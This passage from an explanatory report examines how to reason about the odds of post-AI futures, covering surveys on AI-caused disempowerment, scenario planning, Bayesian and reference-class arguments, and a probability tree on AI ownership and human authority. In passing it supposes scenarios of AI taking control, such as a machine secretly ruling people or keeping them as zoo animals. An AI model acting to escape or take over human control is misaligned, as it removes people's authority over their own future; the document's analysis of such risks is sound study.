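The surveyed economists also estimated the chance that the United States would adopt certain policies by the end of 2026. Their median estimate was below 1 percent for a basic income of $1,000 a month and 15 percent for a public AI programme costing 0.4 percent of GDP. Some respondents thought rapid AI progress would make a basic income inevitable, but a basic income would still leave AI systems in private ownership.

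In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question, the best-known one about human authority, covers only the loss of that authority. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which are very different outcomes. The other 90 percent is not the probability of a humanist future, because it includes futures in which a few people control obedient machines and others in which no one builds advanced AI.

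Forecasts of a future without a singularity are also indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 20 percent chance that their panel would not agree before 2100 that AI had passed the institute's threshold. That figure combines the chances of technical failure, bans and catastrophes, and excludes futures in which AI passes the threshold but no singularity follows.

Published odds are hard to find for common ownership of automated production, abundance without prices, or superintelligence that people keep within limits. Forecasters could easily write a question about ownership, such as what share of the world's AI computing power public bodies will own in 2040. Human authority over AI is harder to measure, because an official who approves everything a machine recommends may hold formal power without making any real decisions.

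## Reasoning about plausibility when evidence is thin

Without published odds on ownership or human authority, anyone comparing these futures has to rely partly on general arguments, such as arguments from what happened in similar cases or from how many things would have to go right. Several of these arguments can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how someone sets them up.

### Plausible and probable

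Organisations that plan for the long term often write scenarios, accounts of how the future might unfold. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues recommend writing several plausible scenarios to cope with uncertainty instead of trying to predict what will happen.

Planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The oil company Shell avoided doing so in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities assume a complete list of outcomes, and planners can't list outcomes they haven't thought of. Cross-impact analysis, another method, requires probabilities. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) traces the history of both terms and argues that planners should combine them in more ways instead of choosing one.

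A plausible scenario can show that a future deserves attention, or refute the claim that no alternative exists, but it can't show that one future is more likely than another. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if it has enough evidence to count as "occurrable". Two futures can both meet that standard even if one is a hundred times as likely as the other. A government needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

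Probabilities can mislead when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Suppose a planner gives private, public and mixed ownership of AI chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent. These add up to 100, which leaves nothing for an arrangement the planner overlooked, such as AI systems that own themselves. If the planner reserves 25 percent for surprises and reduces the other figures in proportion, they fall to 37.5, 22.5 and 15 percent.

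Planners who ask for plausible rather than probable futures hope that people will consider a wider range. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this by asking people for extreme values of quantities such as British deaths from coronavirus. People asked for extreme but "plausible" values gave much the same answers as people asked for "probable" ones. Only the word "surprising" produced more extreme answers. The experiment concerned the pandemic and the housing market, so the result may not apply to the distant future. If it does, a panel that lists plausible futures and leaves out the end of capitalism may have listed only the futures it thought probable.

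### Extraordinary claims and reference classes

Many people hold that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, and Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion relies partly on this rule. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a chance of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 2 percent after evidence with a factor of 20. Three independent pieces of such evidence would raise it to 89 percent. Three benchmark results from the same company are not independent, so they would raise it by much less.

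Before applying the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, someone has to choose the starting odds, because the rule doesn't determine which claims are extraordinary. Growth of 30 percent a year would be extraordinary after 150 years of American growth near 2 percent. But an economy in which machines did every job and growth stayed at 2 percent would also be unlike anything in history.

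People often get starting odds from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. A formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1)/(cases + 2). If the cases are steam power, electricity and computers, none of which raised growth tenfold within fifty years, AI has a 20 percent chance of doing so. If the cases are instead the moves to farming and to industry, both of which eventually raised growth more than tenfold, the estimate is 75 percent.

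Neither class is a fair sample. The class containing the moves to farming and industry could hardly include a failure, because historians remember those moves for the faster growth that followed. The other class counts steam as a failure only because of the fifty-year limit, although steam helped drive the industrial revolution. A better class would group technologies by something people could have known in advance, such as whether they replaced the input that limited growth, but it might have too few members to be useful.

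The same difficulty affects forecasts about ownership. The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed estimating how long something will last from its age alone. Something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Industrial capitalism is about 250 years old, so its chance of ending within 50 years would be 17 percent. Private ownership of farmland is at least 4,000 years old, so its chance would be about 1 percent. Gott's formula includes no rule for choosing between these ages, and it takes no account of AI.

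### Is this an exceptional time?

A singularity in the next few decades would make the present one of the most important periods in history, which some people find suspicious. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill turned this suspicion into an argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He asks whether people alive today are among the million most influential people who will ever live, and defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by directly spending a given amount of resources.

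If 100 trillion people are still to come, the starting chance is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and that the case for an imminent turning point is mostly informal arguments.

He also calls the claim "fishy". If a dealer turns over a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should suspect their reasoning. One of his examples is Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because Qin did unify China, and later dynasties kept trying to preserve or restore that unity for two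 thousand years.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the present is exceptional whether or not AI changes anything. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky therefore expects growth to slow down, explode and then hit its limits, or end in a collapse.

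Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, responds to readers who objected that people could keep creating more value without using more materials. The objection is fair as a point about GDP, which measures value rather than weight. But even if the galaxy held a billion billion times as many people as Earth does now, each of them would have to be about 10^52 times as rich as people are today, and it is hard to say what someone that rich could buy.

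Karnofsky and MacAskill disagree less than they appear to. MacAskill accepts that economic growth can't continue at its current rate indefinitely, and considers this the best argument against his own position. But the argument applies to a period of several thousand years, not specifically to the next few decades. If growth can continue at this rate for at most 82 more centuries, and a singularity is equally likely in each, the chance in any one century is 1.2 percent. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to 10 percent, whereas reaching 10 percent from MacAskill's starting point would take a factor of 10 million. The calculation assumes that a singularity will happen at some point, which Karnofsky's argument doesn't establish, because growth could fade away instead.

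Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticizes MacAskill's starting point for assuming a vast future population, although many people who think this century is decisive think so because humanity might die out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a group will have 10 members or 1,000. A member's chance of being the most influential is the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000, or about 1 in 20, not the 1 in 505 that the average group size would suggest. Similarly, if there is a 10 percent chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, a given reader's chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000.

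MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time as people learned more, so later generations should have more influence than we do. For example, an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most threats to humanity. Mogensen replies that this makes the present the most influential time so far, which is itself a claim that the present is exceptional.

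MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Since 2017 he had informally compared forecasts from the "outside view", which expects broad trends to continue, with forecasts from the "inside view", which reasons about how a particular process works. He thought the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a formal record, and without one it is hard to know how many failed predictions he forgot. He also said superforecasters did not share many of his views.

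The argument about exceptional times is strongest against claims that present events will permanently determine the future, such as L Rudolf L's fear that whoever owns capital when full automation arrives will always stay ahead. It is much weaker against a prediction of a decade of 30 percent growth, which later generations might see as one upheaval among many.

### Detailed stories and missing alternatives

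The prediction that private ownership of AI will end by 2060 is at least as likely to come true as a longer version in which AI puts most people out of work, a new party wins an election, and the party nationalises every AI company by 2060. This is because private ownership ends in every future where the longer version comes true. Many people would still find the longer version more convincing because it explains how the change happens. If the unemployment has a 50 percent chance, the election victory then has a 40 percent chance, and nationalisation after that has a 30 percent chance, the whole story has a 6 percent chance.

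In a 1973 paper quoted by Derbyshire and colleagues, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how plausible a scenario for it seems. Adding detail to a scenario can therefore make it seem more likely while reducing its actual probability.

Under this rule, a story can't be more probable than its least probable part, but an unfamiliar story isn't necessarily less probable than a familiar one. "Private owners keep everything until 2100" also requires many things to happen, including a long series of elections that the owners' opponents either lose or don't use to change who owns what. A broad claim can also come true in many ways. If ten different stories about the end of private ownership each had a 6 percent chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of private ownership ending in one of those ways would be 60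 percent.

A saying usually credited to Fredric Jameson or Slavoj Žižek is that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. This may well be true as a remark about culture, but its strength as an argument that capitalism will last depends on how likely people were to find an alternative if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a workable alternative exists, and then nobody finds one. Their estimate should fall to 9 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of finding an existing alternative, but only to 44 percent if it had a 20 percent chance.

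The end of the world is also easier to imagine because it requires less detail. Anyone can picture an empty city, but picturing an economy without private capital means working out rules for investment, housing and work. Lange, Meidner and Frase proposed such rules, and readers mostly question how a society would adopt and keep them. The same caution applies when people can't imagine what jobs will remain after automation, or how anyone could control a mind far more capable than their own, and conclude that it's impossible.

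### Can anyone judge what comes after the break?

If Vinge is right that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, claims about ownership or human authority in that period seem worthless. This applies equally to predictions that luxury communism will arrive, that shareholders will own everything, or that machines will take over. It even counts against Vinge's own expectation that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool. Nor does it make private ownership the default, because someone who knows nothing about a future has no reason to think the present arrangement more likely than any other.

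A weak chess player who can't predict a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win, and that each of its bishops will stay on squares of one colour. Similarly, some constraints would apply to any intelligence. *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns* (Selin, 2025) likewise advises business leaders to work out what won't change so they can see more clearly what might.

| Constraint | What probably still holds | What remains open |
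|---|---|---|
| Physics | Distant places can't all wait for orders from one centre | Whether people or machines make the local decisions |
| Scarcity | Some rule decides who uses limited energy and land | Whether the rule is a price, a vote or a command |
| Selection | Whatever grows and copies itself fastest becomes common | Whether anyone can stop the competition |
| Strategic interaction | Parties that can harm one another have reason to bargain | Whether people are among those parties |

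Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth. To a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would be like waiting 19 hours for a message, so even a single worldwide AI might have to leave many decisions to its local parts.

Selection and bargaining are less certain to persist than the laws of physics, because they require more than one party. People can also misjudge a constraint. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could shine for only some tens of millions of years, because nobody yet knew that nuclear fusion powers it.

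These constraints allow limited judgements about what comes after a singularity. Some arrangement for allocating scarce resources will probably exist, and if several powerful parties remain, it may resemble property. The constraints don't show whether people will be among the owners, or whether anyone will listen to them. To judge that, a forecaster has to consider conditions before the singularity, such as who controls the chips and what goals developers have trained into their AI systems, and whether those conditions would last.

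### Where scenarios come from

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017), ranging from a libertarian utopia to an AI that keeps people as zoo animals. In three of them no superintelligence emerges, because people destroy themselves first, ban the research through a surveillance state, or return to simpler technology. Tegmark could have divided any of the twelve into several more, so this count doesn't imply that such futures have a 25 percent chance.

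Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, arranges the twelve scenarios as six pairs of opposites and proposes a middle option for each. One is private ownership with limits, which falls between a libertarian utopia with full property rights and an egalitarian one without them. Another is an AI that gives advice, which falls between an AI that secretly protects people like a god and one that people enslave.

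The method works less well when the two outcomes aren't opposite ends of one scale. Harillo Pla contrasts rule by a benevolent AI dictator with human self-destruction, and proposes shared government by people and AI as the middle outcome. Shared government is a reasonable third possibility, but it isn't halfway between the other two.

He also suggests that several outcomes could happen together. An AI might create a libertarian utopia in one place and rule another as a benevolent dictator, or treat the same people differently at different times. This is a useful correction to lists of futures that each have one system for the whole world, because present economies already mix private, public and common ownership. But in his mixed future, the AI chooses what each group gets, so people lack final authority everywhere, even though property arrangements vary from place to place.

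Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, generated scenarios more systematically. They wanted to know what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets, so they asked what Earth could be like in 1,000 years. They started with three variables:

- **Economy:** scarcity or abundance.
- **Politics:** rule by one, by few, by all or by none.
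- **Society:** hierarchical or egalitarian.

These give 16 combinations. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues scored each pair of values for consistency. A language model drafted the arguments, and they checked and corrected them. They rejected rule by one person in an egalitarian society, for example, and kept only three combinations. The same process reduced 360 combinations of technological features to 11. They grouped some of these together, then joined the two sets to produce ten scenarios. Four of the scenarios keep growing, three have stable economies without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, and one alternates between growth and collapse. Only one grows fast enough that people might spread to other stars.

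Haqq-Misra and colleagues say they assign no probabilities, so this doesn't mean that rapid growth has a one in ten chance. They also excluded human extinction from the start. The consistency scores matter even more for the futures in dispute here, because in the three surviving combinations abundance occurs only with equality, and scarcity only with hierarchy. That rules out two of Frase's four futures, rentism (abundance with hierarchy) and socialism (scarcity with equality). Frase would presumably score those pairs differently, and abundance with hierarchy doesn't seem inconsistent if, for example, a company charged for every use of a replicator.

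A systematic grid is still better than a list for finding neglected combinations, and it lets critics see exactly which judgement they reject. But it can't make up for a missing variable. The economic variable here is how plentiful things are, so the grid doesn't distinguish private from public ownership of the same machines.

### A tree with four questions

A simple tree shows how assumptions about these futures combine. It asks four questions about the year 2100:

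1. Has there been an intelligence explosion?
2. Has economic growth become explosive?
3. Do private owners hold most of the machines?
4. Do people keep authority over the machines?

All the numbers are invented. If each answer has a 50 percent chance of being yes, whatever the other answers are, each of the 16 complete paths has a chance of about 6 percent. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes. In the last two columns, the chance that people keep authority is 20 percent if there has been an explosion and 80 percent if there hasn't.

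| Outcome | All answers 50% | Explosion 10% | Private ownership 90% | Authority depends on explosion | Authority depends on explosion, explosion 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to all four questions | 6% | 1% | 11% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| No explosion and no explosive growth | 25% | 45% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| No private majority, people keep authority | 25% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 37% |
| People keep authority | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 74% |

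No complete story is likely in any column of the table. The most probable path across all the columns has an 18 percent chance. For a single path to reach 50 percent, someone would have to be about 84 percent sure of each of the four answers.

Making private ownership more likely doesn't change the chance of avoiding both kinds of singularity, but only because the tree has no link between ownership and singularities. If private investment makes an explosion more likely, as the spending of 2026 suggests it might, that chance would change. The estimate for human authority also depends on whether the tree links authority to an explosion. In the two columns where an explosion has an even chance, the estimate is 50 percent with or without the link. When an explosion is unlikely, the estimate is 74 percent with the link and 50 percent without it.

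Giving every answer 50 percent isn't neutral either. If the third question offered three equally likely answers (private, public or machine ownership), the chance of private ownership would fall from 50 to 33 percent, and the chance of yes to all four questions would fall from 6 to 4 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about the future.
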